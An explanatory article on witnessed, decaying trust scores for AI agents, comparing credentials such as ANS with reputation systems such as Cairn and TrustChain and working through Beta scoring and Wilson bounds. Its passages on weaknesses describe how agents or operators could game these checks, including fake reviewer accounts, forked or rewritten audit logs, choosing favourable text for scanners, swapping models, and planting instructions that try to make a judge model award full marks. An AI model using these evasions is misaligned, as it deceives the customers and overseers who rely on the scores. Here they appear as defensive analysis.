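# Witnessed, Decaying Trust Scores for AI Agents: How Reputation Is Earned from Observed Behaviour

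## What an earned trust score is and how it differs from a credential

A trust score for an AI agent is a number that estimates how the agent will behave next. An agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that acts through tools, payments or messages under a persistent name or cryptographic key. A scoring service calculates the score from reports by parties that have observed the agent's behaviour. A credential, by contrast, is an authority's signed statement that the agent has some identity, permission or quality, and it holds until it expires or the authority withdraws it. An earned score has no expiry date, but it gradually loses force unless new observations come in.

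Suppose a company's purchasing agent wants 3,000 supplier invoices checked for duplicates and will pay $150. Two agents, Alder and Birch, offer to do it, and the purchasing agent has dealt with neither. Alder holds a certificate, valid for a year from last March, showing that an accounting firm operates Alder and has authorised it to read financial records. Birch has no certificate, but it has forty reports from earlier customers, thirty-six of them favourable and the newest five weeks old.

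Alder's certificate identifies a firm to sue if the invoices leak, and an impostor would need that firm's private key to pass itself off as Alder. But the certificate doesn't show whether Alder is good at finding duplicates, and it may not describe the software running today. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate stays valid and the address still responds, but the code is no longer what the auditors saw. Other checks have similar limits. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, point out that registries and code signing verify software at the moment of publication, and that public key infrastructure (the system of certificates behind the padlock in a web browser) establishes who operates a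 service, "not how well it performs".

Birch's record shows how it has performed, but it has the opposite gaps from a credential. Thirty-six out of forty gives a score of 0.90, which doesn't show who the forty customers were, whether they were real customers, or whether any of them wanted something as hard as this job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. There may also be nobody to sue if Birch leaks the invoices.

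### From an event to a decision

A trust score starts with an event, such as Birch delivering a list of duplicate invoices. A witness, meaning any party other than Birch that observed or checked the work, then files a report, which is a signed or logged judgement of that one interaction. Birch's own assessment does not count. In Cairn, the reputation service that Chard and colleagues built at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, the witness is normally the customer. An agent looks up a counterpart before using it and afterwards submits a rating between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless). The rating carries full weight if the witness used the service directly and half weight if the witness only inspected it.

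A formula then turns the reports into a score. It starts from a prior, which is the score an agent has before there is any evidence about it. Cairn sets the prior at 0.5 and shows a confidence of zero beside it, so that an agent with no record does not look like one with a long record of mediocre work. The formula is a version of Beta scoring, which keeps running totals of good and bad evidence.

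Those totals shrink with time. Decay is the gradual loss of old evidence's weight, or of the score itself, when no new reports arrive. Cairn halves the weight every three days. Under that rule, Birch's newest report, now thirty-five days old, would keep about one three-thousandth of its original weight, and Birch would look almost like a newcomer. With a half-life of ninety days, the same report would keep 76 per cent. The right half-life depends on how fast agents change, which the formula does not specify. The score drifts back towards the prior rather than zero, so a bad record fades too.

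Scores and credentials probably differ most in how they are renewed. The firm behind Alder can typically renew its certificate by proving again that it controls the same domain. Birch cannot renew its own score with a similar proof, because, as Chard and colleagues write, "only fresh third-party evidence keeps a score alive".

The value of a report also depends on who files it. Forty reports from forty unconnected firms are good evidence, but forty from accounts that Birch's owner opened last week provide no evidence. If a scoring service counts both the same way, it gives the owner a reason to open more accounts. The service therefore has to take into account who filed each report, either within the scoring formula or before applying it.

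The last step is deciding whether the score is high enough for the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* reserves the word "reputation" for the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and uses "trust" for the private threshold that a delegator, the party handing over the work, sets for the occasion. A score of 0.90 may be plenty for a $150 invoice check but far too low for access to the company's bank account.

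### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists were modelling trust long before language models. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, treated trust as a judgement that an agent makes from its experience of others' behaviour. Marsh expressed this judgement in simple mathematics, so that a program could store and revise it, and tried it out in a test bed of simple trusting agents. The thesis already contains much of the vocabulary used in later work. It separates general trust in another agent from situational trust, which applies to a particular kind of occasion, and sets a cooperation threshold that situational trust must exceed before the agent relies on the other. It also gives agents a limited memory span.

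Marsh's agents judged mainly from their own experience. Online markets such as eBay pooled the experience of strangers by letting buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale and showing everyone the result. File-sharing networks also needed a way to judge strangers, but had no central company to record ratings. In 2003 Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust, which calculates each participant's standing from everyone's ratings of everyone else. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt proposed a combined trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems in 2006, and Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd surveyed the reputation systems of online services in 2007. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) cites all three works in its history of the "web of agents".

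The ideas came back once AI agents began to hire and pay one another. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared six bases for trust in agent protocols, which they label brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Reputation therefore competes with options such as deposits that a misbehaving agent would lose (stake) and limits on what an agent can do (constraint). ERC-8004, a standard for agents on blockchains, pairs a registry of identities with a registry of feedback, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines whether that feedback can be relied on. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Cairn inherits its arithmetic, including forgetting, from the older systems. Cairn's witnesses are newer, and in one set-up a small language model reads the result of each tool call and writes the rating, so one model's output becomes the evidence about another program's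 conduct.

Some advocates want much more from the idea. *WEB4* (Palatov, 2025) describes a future internet in which trust is "not granted but earned" and every entity carries a permanent, non-transferable token that collects witnesses' testimony. The white paper is a manifesto, and it discloses two US patents on the token framework and funding from a company, MetaLINNX.

### Proposals that start from an authority

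Most institutional effort has gone into credentials. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan adds that much of the discussion was not new, since standards groups have argued about authentication, delegation and accountability for decades.

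The Agent Name Service (ANS), specified by Courtney and colleagues, ties each agent to an internet domain name. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then issues one certificate for the domain and another for a name that includes the software version, such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, and records the registration in a public log that exposes later tampering. Whenever the operator changes the agent's code, they must register it again under a new version number. ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, with seven specification documents and eleven supporting organisations, according to the foundation.

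Courtney and colleagues write that the registration authority answers one question, "Who are you?", and does not evaluate whether an agent is well governed or well behaved. They assign audits and compliance reports to a separate layer, which changes once a quarter or once a year. Behavioural reputation is a further layer, based on transaction records, settlement rates and disputes, and can change within seconds. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still calls the specifications drafts and states the same limit: "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

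GoDaddy has a commercial interest in ANS because it sells domain names and ANS requires every agent to have one. Courtney, the lead author, works there. GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer writes in a Fortune opinion piece, *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026), that ANS lets a business verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether its owner or software has changed. The piece discloses the company's role. Its claim about software goes beyond what the draft supports. The log proves which version the operator declared and when. The draft's monitors compare DNS records and published descriptions with the log, and the draft leaves proof of what code is running to future work. An operator who swaps the model without registering the change breaks the rules, but the certificate will not show the change.

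In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, also called for a common identity system that would give AI agents something like a digital birth certificate. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports his remarks and adds that federal agencies don't yet have a unified system of this kind. Cossa's office planned to start pilots in the autumn. A credential fits this setting well because a government department already has the authority to admit its own agents and to shut them out. An open market has no body with that authority unless its participants agree on one.

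*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an early draft for a proposed agent protocol called AGTP, would have the authority issue the score too. A "governance authority" computes a score between 0 and 1 and signs it together with the time of computation. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. The score is separate from the agent's "trust tier", which records how strongly the authority has verified its identity. An agent in the top tier may score 0.30 for poor conduct, and one with an unverified affiliation may score 0.85. The scheme is modelled on credit bureaus, so several scorers may rate the same agent, each with its own secret formula, and whoever relies on a score chooses which scorer to believe.

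This score concerns behaviour, but it falls short of a witnessed, decaying score. Hood's draft reserves a slot for the testimony of other agents but does not specify how to collect it, and in the sample record that slot is empty even though the overall score is 0.78. The draft recommends freshness limits ranging from 24 hours for read-only queries to 30 seconds for purchases. These limits run from when the score was computed, not from when the evidence was gathered, so an authority could meet them by recomputing every 30 seconds from year-old records. Hood also concedes that a score based mainly on compliance with the issuer's own policies shows only whether the issuer trusts the agent, and that an attacker who takes over the issuer can give any agent under its authority any score. Hood works at Nomotic, Inc., and the draft admits agents to its top tier only if they are packaged in a format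 called .nomo.

### What each side says the other cannot do

Critics of credentials say they don't show how an agent will behave once admitted. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) says the web's new identity layer will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. Chard and colleagues make the same complaint about services that degrade or change after someone has checked them. A certificate issued in March won't reflect a decline in May unless the issuing authority is monitoring the service and revokes the certificate.

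Those who start from identity reply that a score must be attached to an identity. An agent that can easily drop its name can also drop its record, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation alone may then fail to discipline it, because the agent can take the money and return under another name. A score is also little help to an honest newcomer, which has no record, whereas a certificate works on the first day. Nor does a good record identify anyone who would pay for damage the agent causes.

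Both complaints seem right, and they do not conflict. A credential can supply the persistent name to which reports attach. Courtney and colleagues plan for this: a scoring service can gather an agent's history under its domain name, which stays the same across versions. But if Birch's operator registers a domain and later replaces the model, the new Birch inherits thirty-six favourable reports about the old one. Filing the history under the versioned name would prevent this, but then every small bug fix would erase the record. Letting old reports decay is a rough compromise. With a half-life of three days, about 4 per cent of the old evidence would still count two weeks after the switch; with a half-life of ninety days, half would still count after three months.

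## Recording what an agent did and who saw it

A scoring service needs some reason to believe that the reported event took place before it can weigh a report. Suppose one of Birch's forty reports comes from a furniture importer, which gives Birch 0.9 for checking its invoices. If the report contains only that number, anyone with an account could have sent it without ever hiring Birch.

Cairn lets a witness add a description of the task, a written rationale, a list of failures, measurements, and separate marks for seven qualities such as accuracy, latency and safety. These details make a report more useful, because a later reader can see whether the importer's job resembled the one at hand. They don't make the report much harder to fake, since a language model can invent a plausible invoice job in a second.

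Proof of payment is harder to fake. A receipt shows that $150 moved from the importer's account to Birch's, so a liar must at least move some money. But if Birch's owner controls both accounts, the money comes straight back and the fake costs only the transaction fees. Pelto (2026) proposes a protocol for measuring how agents behave, the *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, and warns that patient adversaries with enough capital can build payment histories that look exactly like honest ones. The protocol therefore forbids treating an agent as trusted on economic evidence alone.

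A record that both parties sign also establishes what the payment was for, so the importer can't invent a job that Birch never accepted and Birch can't deny one that it did. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) argues that requiring two signatures makes forgery harder, because a forger has to steal keys instead of just making up identities. This is true for a forger who wants to impersonate an existing customer, but an owner who generates both keys can sign a false record without stealing any.

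The strongest evidence for a report is a check that anyone can re-run. If the importer publishes the invoices and Birch's list of duplicates, a stranger can repeat the comparison without trusting either of them. Few customers will publish their invoices, so most reports will rest on weaker evidence.

### TrustChain's two-sided records

TrustChain, from Delft University of Technology, is a design for records that both parties sign. *Trustchain protocol* (Pouwelse, 2018) presents it as a ledger that lets strangers deal with each other without a central platform such as eBay or Airbnb, and rules out transactions that only one party signs. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) adds a trust score and new kinds of record, including some for the actions of AI agents. These two documents and Pelto's are individual Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone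 may submit to the IETF, which has endorsed none of them. Pelto's draft expired on 6 October 2026, and Iftode's expires on 11 December.

In TrustChain, each participant keeps a personal chain instead of sharing a single ledger. The chain is a numbered list of signed blocks, and its owner may only add to it. Each exchange adds one block to each party's chain. Suppose the importer's chain has 211 blocks and Birch's has 57.

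1. The importer's software writes a proposal as its block 212. The block contains both public keys, the job description, the time and the hash of block 211. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing a single character of the data changes the hash.) The software then hashes the new block and signs the result.
2. Birch checks that the proposal names Birch's own key, that the signature is valid, and that the block doesn't conflict with any block it already holds.
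3. Birch writes an agreement as its block 58. This contains an exact copy of the job description, a pointer to the importer's block 212 and the hash of Birch's own block 57. Birch signs it and sends it back.
4. The importer checks that the copy matches the original and stores Birch's half beside its own.

Because each block contains the previous block's hash, the blocks form a chain:

hash of block *n* = SHA-256(contents of block *n*, including the hash of block *n* − 1)

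SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If Birch alters block 40, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the copy of the hash stored in block 41. Birch can quickly repair the mismatch by recomputing and re-signing every block from 41 onwards, because it holds the key. But it can't change the copies its customers hold. A hotel that signed for block 45 still has the original, which no longer matches block 45 in Birch's repaired chain.

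That pair of blocks is proof of fraud. Birch would also create such a pair if it wrote a second block 58, replacing the importer's job with one for a friendlier customer, and showed that version to new clients. Each version is valid by itself, but anyone who holds both can show that one key signed two different blocks with the same number, without having to judge whose story is true. Iftode's draft also counts signing two different agreements to one proposal as fraud. Software that finds either kind of fraud must record it and should pass the evidence on, and the offender's trust score drops to zero.

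However, somebody has to hold both versions to detect the fork. *XChange* (2020), a trading system built on TrustChain, avoids a single shared ledger but accepts that some fraud may go undetected for a time as a result. In *ConTrib*, a similar system of personal ledgers, users catch duplicate ledgers by continually exchanging records and comparing them with the ones they already know. If Birch's old and new customers never compare records, directly or through others, the fork stays hidden.

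The rule also penalizes honest mistakes. An agent may reuse a block number if its operator restores it from an old backup, or if two copies of it run under one key. Iftode's draft makes no exception for either case.

Birch could instead leave off the end of its chain. If it shows only the first fifty blocks while the importer holds Birch's signed block 58, at least eight are missing, but a new client can learn this only from the importer or someone with its records. A gap in the middle is easier to see. Software may only warn about such a gap and must not reject the blocks around it, because blocks can arrive out of order.

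Birch may also refuse to sign, which leaves the proposal in the importer's chain as an orphan with no matching half. Pouwelse suggests splitting a large transaction into small ones to limit the loss when a partner stops responding, but leaves deliberate refusal as an open problem. Refusal matters for reputation because, if the importer later finds that Birch missed forty duplicates, it can make a two-sided record of the failure only if Birch signs the complaint. Two signatures therefore work best for facts that both parties accept at the outset, such as the job, the price and the deadline. A complaint usually has to be a one-sided report that points to such a record.

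### Entries an agent writes about itself

Much of what an agent does has no counterparty. It may run a tool on its own machine, call a service that doesn't use TrustChain, or choose between two courses of action. Iftode's draft records these actions in "audit blocks", which go into the same chain but name the agent itself as the other party. At the recommended setting, they cover tool calls, errors, the model's decisions, configuration or permission changes, and human interventions.

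An agent's audit blocks don't raise its standing with others, because the agent writes them about itself. Birch could write ten thousand flattering entries overnight. The draft therefore excludes audit blocks from the interaction network it uses to compute trust, although a broken or badly signed block can still lower the score. Pelto's protocol is slightly more lenient. It gives an agent's statement about itself a base weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for an independent scanner's statement, but excludes the agent's statement from network-wide totals.

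Even as a private log, a chain of audit blocks is weak evidence, because no customer holds a copy of any block. The operator can discard everything after block 300, write a more favourable history and re-sign it, and the new hashes will all be consistent. The draft's ten validity checks don't catch backdated blocks, since the only dates they reject are those more than five minutes in the future.

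An outside time stamp limits this kind of rewriting. The agent sends the hash of its latest block to a time-stamping authority, a public append-only log or an independent witness, and stores the signed reply in its chain. Iftode recommends doing this every hundred blocks or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If Birch gets a stamp at block 300 at noon on Monday, anyone who has the stamp can detect a later change to blocks 1 to 300. But if Birch wrongly deletes a client's file that evening and logs the deletion as block 340, its operator has until the next stamp to remove the entry.

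Time stamps leave two other gaps. A time-stamping authority stamps whatever hash it receives, so an operator could keep two versions of the log, have both stamped, and show an auditor the more favourable one. Time stamps also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Iftode's remedy for missing entries is a proxy program outside the agent that intercepts its web traffic and writes the blocks without the agent's help. This protects against a careless or compromised agent, but less against a dishonest operator, who normally runs the proxy as well.

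### Scanners and judge models as witnesses

Customers are busy and may not report, so some designs use software instead. In Pelto's protocol, independent services called oracle scanners measure agents. The agent sends a scanner up to 100,000 characters of text, labelled with the kind of activity it comes from. The scanner replies with a one-time number, which the agent signs to prove that the request is fresh. The scanner then scores the text from 0 to 1 on "coherence drift", "hallucination density" and "alignment friction", where 0 means no measured deviation. It signs the scores, and the agent adds its own signature and broadcasts them. Other agents check both signatures and update their own trust estimates without contacting a central server.

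A scanner's operator may not run any agent the scanner measures, and must publish the scanner's method, software version and the date of the last revision. The draft doesn't specify how to compute the three marks. Every five minutes, one scanner sends a test text to all the others. If a scanner's marks differ from the majority's by more than 0.05, the network suspends that scanner until somebody reviews it. An agent marked by fewer than three scanners can't have a trust score above 0.6.

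The cross-check measures agreement between scanners, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. Scanners that share a flawed method will agree, while an honest scanner with a better method may differ by more than 0.05 and lose its place. A corrupt scanner can also tell which text is the test, so it can mark that one honestly and falsify its results for the rest.

A more basic weakness is that the agent chooses which text is scanned. Birch can send its best work, or send text from a good model while a cheaper one checks the invoices. Pelto calls model substitution a fundamental limitation and argues that frequent scans will reveal a swap fairly soon, but they will do so only if the scanned text comes from the model doing the work.

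Pelto also describes "trust laundering", in which an agent keeps its score fresh by submitting trivial text. To deter this, each scan request must include the solution to a puzzle that takes about a million hash operations, or 50 to 200 milliseconds on ordinary hardware. The puzzle takes so little computation that an honest agent can solve it every minute, so a launderer can too. Scanners must also reject text with less than 2.5 bits of entropy per character, which excludes strings of one repeated letter. A stock paragraph of ordinary English would pass, because it has about four bits per character.

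For a business, the larger concern may be confidentiality. The scanner's operator sees everything Birch submits, which could include its customers' invoices. The draft forbids operators to share the text or keep it longer than the measurement requires, but gives customers no way to verify that they comply. Even an honest scan measures only how far an agent departs from its usual pattern, so an agent that has always been mediocre may look steady. Pelto therefore requires services without a tested baseline to say so, and to present their marks as indicators of risk rather than verdicts.

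Cairn's automatic witness runs on the customer's side, so the rated party doesn't choose which interactions to submit. Chard and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that observes every web search and tool call. It sends each call and an excerpt of the result to a small judge model, which rates them against Cairn's written rubric. A separate program checks the rating's format before sending it to Cairn. Chard and colleagues say the judge adds negligible cost to the call it rates, and users can choose how often it reports.

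This arrangement works even for services whose operators have never heard of Cairn, and a poor service can't block a bad rating by refusing to sign. But the service also has no signature to help it show that a complaint is false. Submitting a rating requires only an access key. Anyone can read the ratings without logging in, so a carelessly written rationale may reveal what the customer was working on.

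The judge receives a single call and part of its result. It can detect an error message, an empty page or an obvious evasion, but it can't detect that Birch missed forty duplicates unless the excerpt shows them. The result may also contain text written to manipulate the judge, such as an instruction to award full marks. The rubric assigns any such attempt 0.0, its lowest mark. This is sensible, but the judge applying the rule is also the target of the manipulation, so a successful attempt may not receive that mark.

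Chard and colleagues tried the rubric on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A judge model rated three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters, producing 14,966 ratings. About 73 per cent of the agents averaged above 0.65 and 10 per cent fell below 0.35, mostly for low effort and self-promotion rather than malice. The judge flagged 18 attempts to plant instructions. An agent's average had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.03) or its "karma" on the site (0.02), so the ratings measured something other than popularity.

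A second judge, from a different developer, re-rated 3,306 of the comments. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.85, with close agreement on very good and very bad comments and an average difference of 0.23 near the middle of the scale. This is good evidence that the rubric produces consistent marks, but weaker evidence that the marks are right, since both judges read the same text and may miss the same problems. Comments are also an easy case because most of what matters about them is in the text, whereas a judge would need to see the invoices to assess much of an invoice check.

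### Notaries and scores that anyone can recompute

A test with known answers avoids some of these problems. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes that an independent attester test the agent. The attester would publish which public test it ran, the random settings it used, and a signed transcript that others can reproduce, without certifying that Birch is good. These statements would go in a public append-only log, similar to Certificate Transparency, which exposes web certificates that an authority should not have issued.

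Suppose the attester plants 200 duplicates in a set of invoices and reports that Birch found 184, or 92 per cent. Anyone who doubts the report can run the same test, though the results may not match exactly because a language model may answer differently each time. If Birch has an independent 92 per cent chance of finding each duplicate, two honest runs will usually agree to within about ten. Re-running the test once would therefore expose a large exaggeration, such as a claim of 200, but probably not a small one, such as 190.

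Re-running a test also doesn't catch a biased choice of test. The attester may plant only the kinds of duplicate that Birch handles well, and every repetition will confirm the result. Mittal acknowledges this limit and adds that some abilities are too expensive to test again or depend on private data. In those cases, the customer must again trust the attester's word. An operator can also tune an agent to a public test. Like a certificate, a transcript becomes outdated when the model changes, so Mittal would discard it whenever the operator declares a new version.

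Customers have some protection against a dishonest attester. Mittal suggests that attesters post a deposit, which a harmed customer could claim if a re-run exposed inflated scores. Customers could also consult several attesters, compare the attesters' predictions with the results they get themselves, and occasionally set tasks whose answers they already know. If the attesters are corrupt, customers can still test agents themselves, at greater cost. The proposal is theoretical, and Mittal's simulation uses preset reliability levels for each provider rather than real language models.

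The same reasoning applies to the score. If a company announces only that Birch has a score of 0.90, customers must trust its arithmetic and its choice of reports, but anyone can recompute the score if the company also publishes the signed reports and the formula. Kroehl, who works at the Zurich company MolTrust, applies this idea to the related question of whether the operator of a closed marketplace has followed its own admission rules. Kroehl's test has five conditions, including at least 101 qualified participants in at least four independent clusters, and no participant with more than a tenth of the voting weight. Because whoever does the count could lie, Kroehl would publish the data, put its fingerprint on several blockchains, and let anyone repeat the count.

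MolTrust's own trust score doesn't yet meet that standard. Its records of interactions carry two signatures that anyone with the right public keys can verify, but one organisation runs the registry that computes the score. In June 2026 the registry held only dozens of agents. In the first phase of Kroehl's scheme, only verifiers under a data-protection contract may repeat the count. A later phase would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the private data it uses.

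Cairn logs every rating, so its software can reproduce each score exactly and its developers can try a new formula on the old evidence. TrustChain has no official score because each participant computes scores from the chains it has collected, and two participants with different collections may get different scores. In all these systems, recomputing the scores reveals arithmetic errors, but not false reports or reports that the operator left out before publishing the data.

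### Good records of bad work

In Mittal's example, an agent preparing a contract review hires another to summarise the clauses on who compensates whom for losses. The summary arrives promptly and reads well, but it mixes up the parties. No error message appears, and the first agent copies the mistake into its report. TrustChain's record of this exchange would show no fault, because both signatures would be valid and the descriptions would match.

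The record could hardly show the mistake. With Iftode's proxy, the customer's software writes the proposal before it sends the request, and the agreement must copy the proposal exactly, so neither half can contain the result. The parties could sign a second pair of blocks after delivery, but that would still be before anyone had found the error. Outcomes don't affect the draft's trust score in any case, so a badly served customer adds as much to an agent's standing as a satisfied one.

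Errors also accumulate when agents pass work along. If three agents in a row are each right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61), even if every hand-over is recorded perfectly. Mittal concludes that no protocol can guarantee a correct answer, because only the application and the people who own it can compare the answer with the facts.

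They may not be able to do so for some time. The importer may learn about the forty missed duplicates from its auditors, four months after it paid Birch and gave it 0.9. The signed record then proves which agent did the job, when and on what terms, which is useful in a dispute. But the importer still has to file a new report saying the work was bad, and Birch has no reason to sign it.

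## Turning reports into a score

A scoring service has 22 reports about an agent, 20 favourable and 2 unfavourable, and must estimate how likely the agent is to do its next job well. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a method that requires little more than counting. Cairn and several other recent systems still use it.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

The method assumes that an agent has some fixed chance θ of doing a job well, which nobody knows. Before any reports arrive, it treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the true value is θ, the chance of seeing r good jobs and s bad ones in a particular order is

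θʳ × (1 − θ)ˢ

For seven good jobs and one bad one, this comes to 0.048 if θ is 0.9 but only 0.0039 if θ is 0.5, so the record makes 0.9 about twelve times as plausible as 0.5. Repeating the calculation for every value of θ traces a curve called a Beta distribution. Its shape depends on two numbers:

α = r + 1 and β = s + 1

The added ones are the prior. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. Each real good report adds 1 to α, each bad one adds 1 to β, and the score is the mean of the curve:

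mean = α / (α + β) = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no reports gets 1/2. Seven good reports and one bad one, Jøsang and Ismail's example, give 8/10, or 0.8. They call 0.8 the most likely value, but it is the average. The curve peaks at 7/8, the raw proportion of good reports, and the average is lower because the curve has a longer tail on the low side.

Two services can merge their records of an agent by adding their good totals together and their bad totals together. This works only if the reports are independent, and Jøsang and Ismail rule out counting the same feedback twice. The formula gives twenty reports from one customer the same weight as twenty reports from twenty customers.

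The arithmetic is simple, but a language model may still get it wrong. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, therefore has each model only count what its counterparts did in public. Ordinary code then turns the counts into scores.

Many jobs fall somewhere between good and bad. Jøsang and Ismail let a customer divide a report between the two totals, and Cairn does the same. If the furniture importer gives Birch 0.9 at full weight, Cairn adds 0.9 to α and 0.1 to β. This loses some information, because ten ratings of 0.9 leave the same totals as nine perfect jobs and one disaster. A customer who could accept small flaws but not a disaster would want to know which had happened. *Reputation*, a review of the field by Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2016), describes systems that keep a separate count for each grade from "very bad" to "very good",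 using the Dirichlet distribution, a relative of the Beta.

Sometimes the customer can grade only a combined result. In *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, Klos and La Poutré (2004) simulated agents that gathered facts from one another and then learned only what fraction of their answers were right. An agent that got 80 per cent right gave each informant whose answer it had used 0.8 of a good report and 0.2 of a bad one. Informants it had overruled got the reverse. Individual reports were often wrong, but over many rounds the scores followed the informants' real abilities.

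### Allowing for short records

A plain average is a poor guide when reports are few. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) gives an example in which the average ranks an item with two positive ratings out of two above an item with 100 out of 101. The Beta mean ranks them more sensibly, giving the first item 0.75 and the second 0.98.

The mean still doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. As Klos and La Poutré illustrate, one success and one failure give 0.5, and so do nine of each, although the second record makes a value near 0.5 much more certain. An agent with no record at all also gets 0.5. Cairn therefore reports a confidence c beside the score:

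c = n / (n + k)

Here n is the effective evidence, meaning the total weight of the reports after any fading with age, and k is a constant that Cairn sets at 3. Three full-weight reports thus give a confidence of one half. Cairn then uses c to pull the mean towards 0.5, a step called shrinkage:

final score = c × mean + (1 − c) × 0.5

For the agent with twenty good reports and two bad ones, all recent and at full weight, the calculation runs as follows.

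1. α = 1 + 20 = 21 and β = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The mean is 21/24 = 0.875.
3. The confidence is 22/25 = 0.88.
4. The final score is 0.88 × 0.875 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.83.

Shrinkage matters most for agents with few ratings. One completely bad report about an unknown agent lowers the mean from 0.5 to 1/3, but the confidence is only 1/4, so the final score is 0.458. Chard and colleagues designed it this way so that one malicious or mistaken witness can't ruin a newcomer's score. One perfect report raises the score only to 0.542. In their trial on Moltbook, each agent had three ratings at half weight, so even perfect ratings could raise its score only to 0.57.

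After shrinkage, the score is no longer the best estimate, because the prior had already moved the mean towards 0.5 and shrinkage moves it further. This is a cautious way to treat good records but a lenient way to treat bad ones. An agent whose only known job was a failure scores nearly as well as one that nobody has tried. The distortion decreases as reports accumulate. When Chard and colleagues simulated agents that were right only some of the time, with honest witnesses and k set at 5, the final scores differed from the true success rates by 0.017 on average. With only 22 reports and the same k, an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time would typically score about 0.72.

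Cairn's confidence measures only how much evidence there is, so eleven good reports and eleven bad ones also give a confidence of 0.88, with a score of 0.5. Taylor and colleagues describe an alternative that measures how much of the curve lies close to the mean. About 90 per cent of the curve lies within 0.1 of the mean for the 20-and-2 record, compared with 34 per cent for two good reports and no bad ones.

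A user can ignore agents whose confidence is too low. Cairn leaves agents below 0.3 out of its recommendations by default, but two full-weight reports are enough to pass that test.

### A lower bound for cautious users

A company about to give an agent access to its bank account cares less about the best estimate of the agent's reliability than about how unreliable the agent could plausibly be, given its record. Statisticians answer this question with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in, say, 95 per cent of cases.

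The formula in most introductory textbooks works badly here. For 20 successes in 22 jobs it gives a range from 0.79 to 1.03, although no success rate can exceed 1. For two successes in two it gives a range of zero width, as if two jobs had settled the matter. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommends a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which stays close to its stated accuracy with as few as three runs. Its lower end is

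[p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of jobs and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 20/22 and n = 22, this becomes (0.996 − 0.149) ÷ 1.175, or about 0.72. Since a 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, the true rate should fall below the bound in only about one case in forty.

The table compares the methods, counting every report in full. The row with 36 successes in 40 is Birch's record.

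| Record | Plain average | Beta mean | Cairn's final score | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 20 of 22 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 100 of 101 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Birch has a slightly lower average than the agent with 22 reports, but it scores higher in the last two columns because its record is longer. The methods can differ widely, as they do for the agent with one failure, which gets almost the full benefit of the doubt under Cairn and none under the Wilson bound.

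*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that settles contradictions in a memory that several agents share. The software uses an agent's plain success rate as the basic trust score, but where the stakes are high it uses the Wilson bound, which the paper calls "conservative trust".

The bound would not suit every decision, because it gives new agents low scores. An agent that never fails needs 35 reports to reach 0.90 and 73 to reach 0.95. If customers required such scores for small jobs, few new agents would get the work they need to build a record. The formula also gives no score for an agent with no reports, so the user has to supply one. Miller's code returns 0, which is the safe choice when the decision is whether to give an agent access to a bank account.

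A similar bound is the value that leaves only a small part of the Beta curve below it. *LiSA* (2026) uses this bound to decide which stored lessons a safety system should rely on. For 20 successes in 22, with 2.5 per cent of the curve below it, the bound is also 0.72. *LiSA* compares it with a cruder bound that always assumes the greatest possible variability. The cruder bound would be 0.62 here, so a clearly reliable agent would wait longer for approval.

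### Making failures count for more

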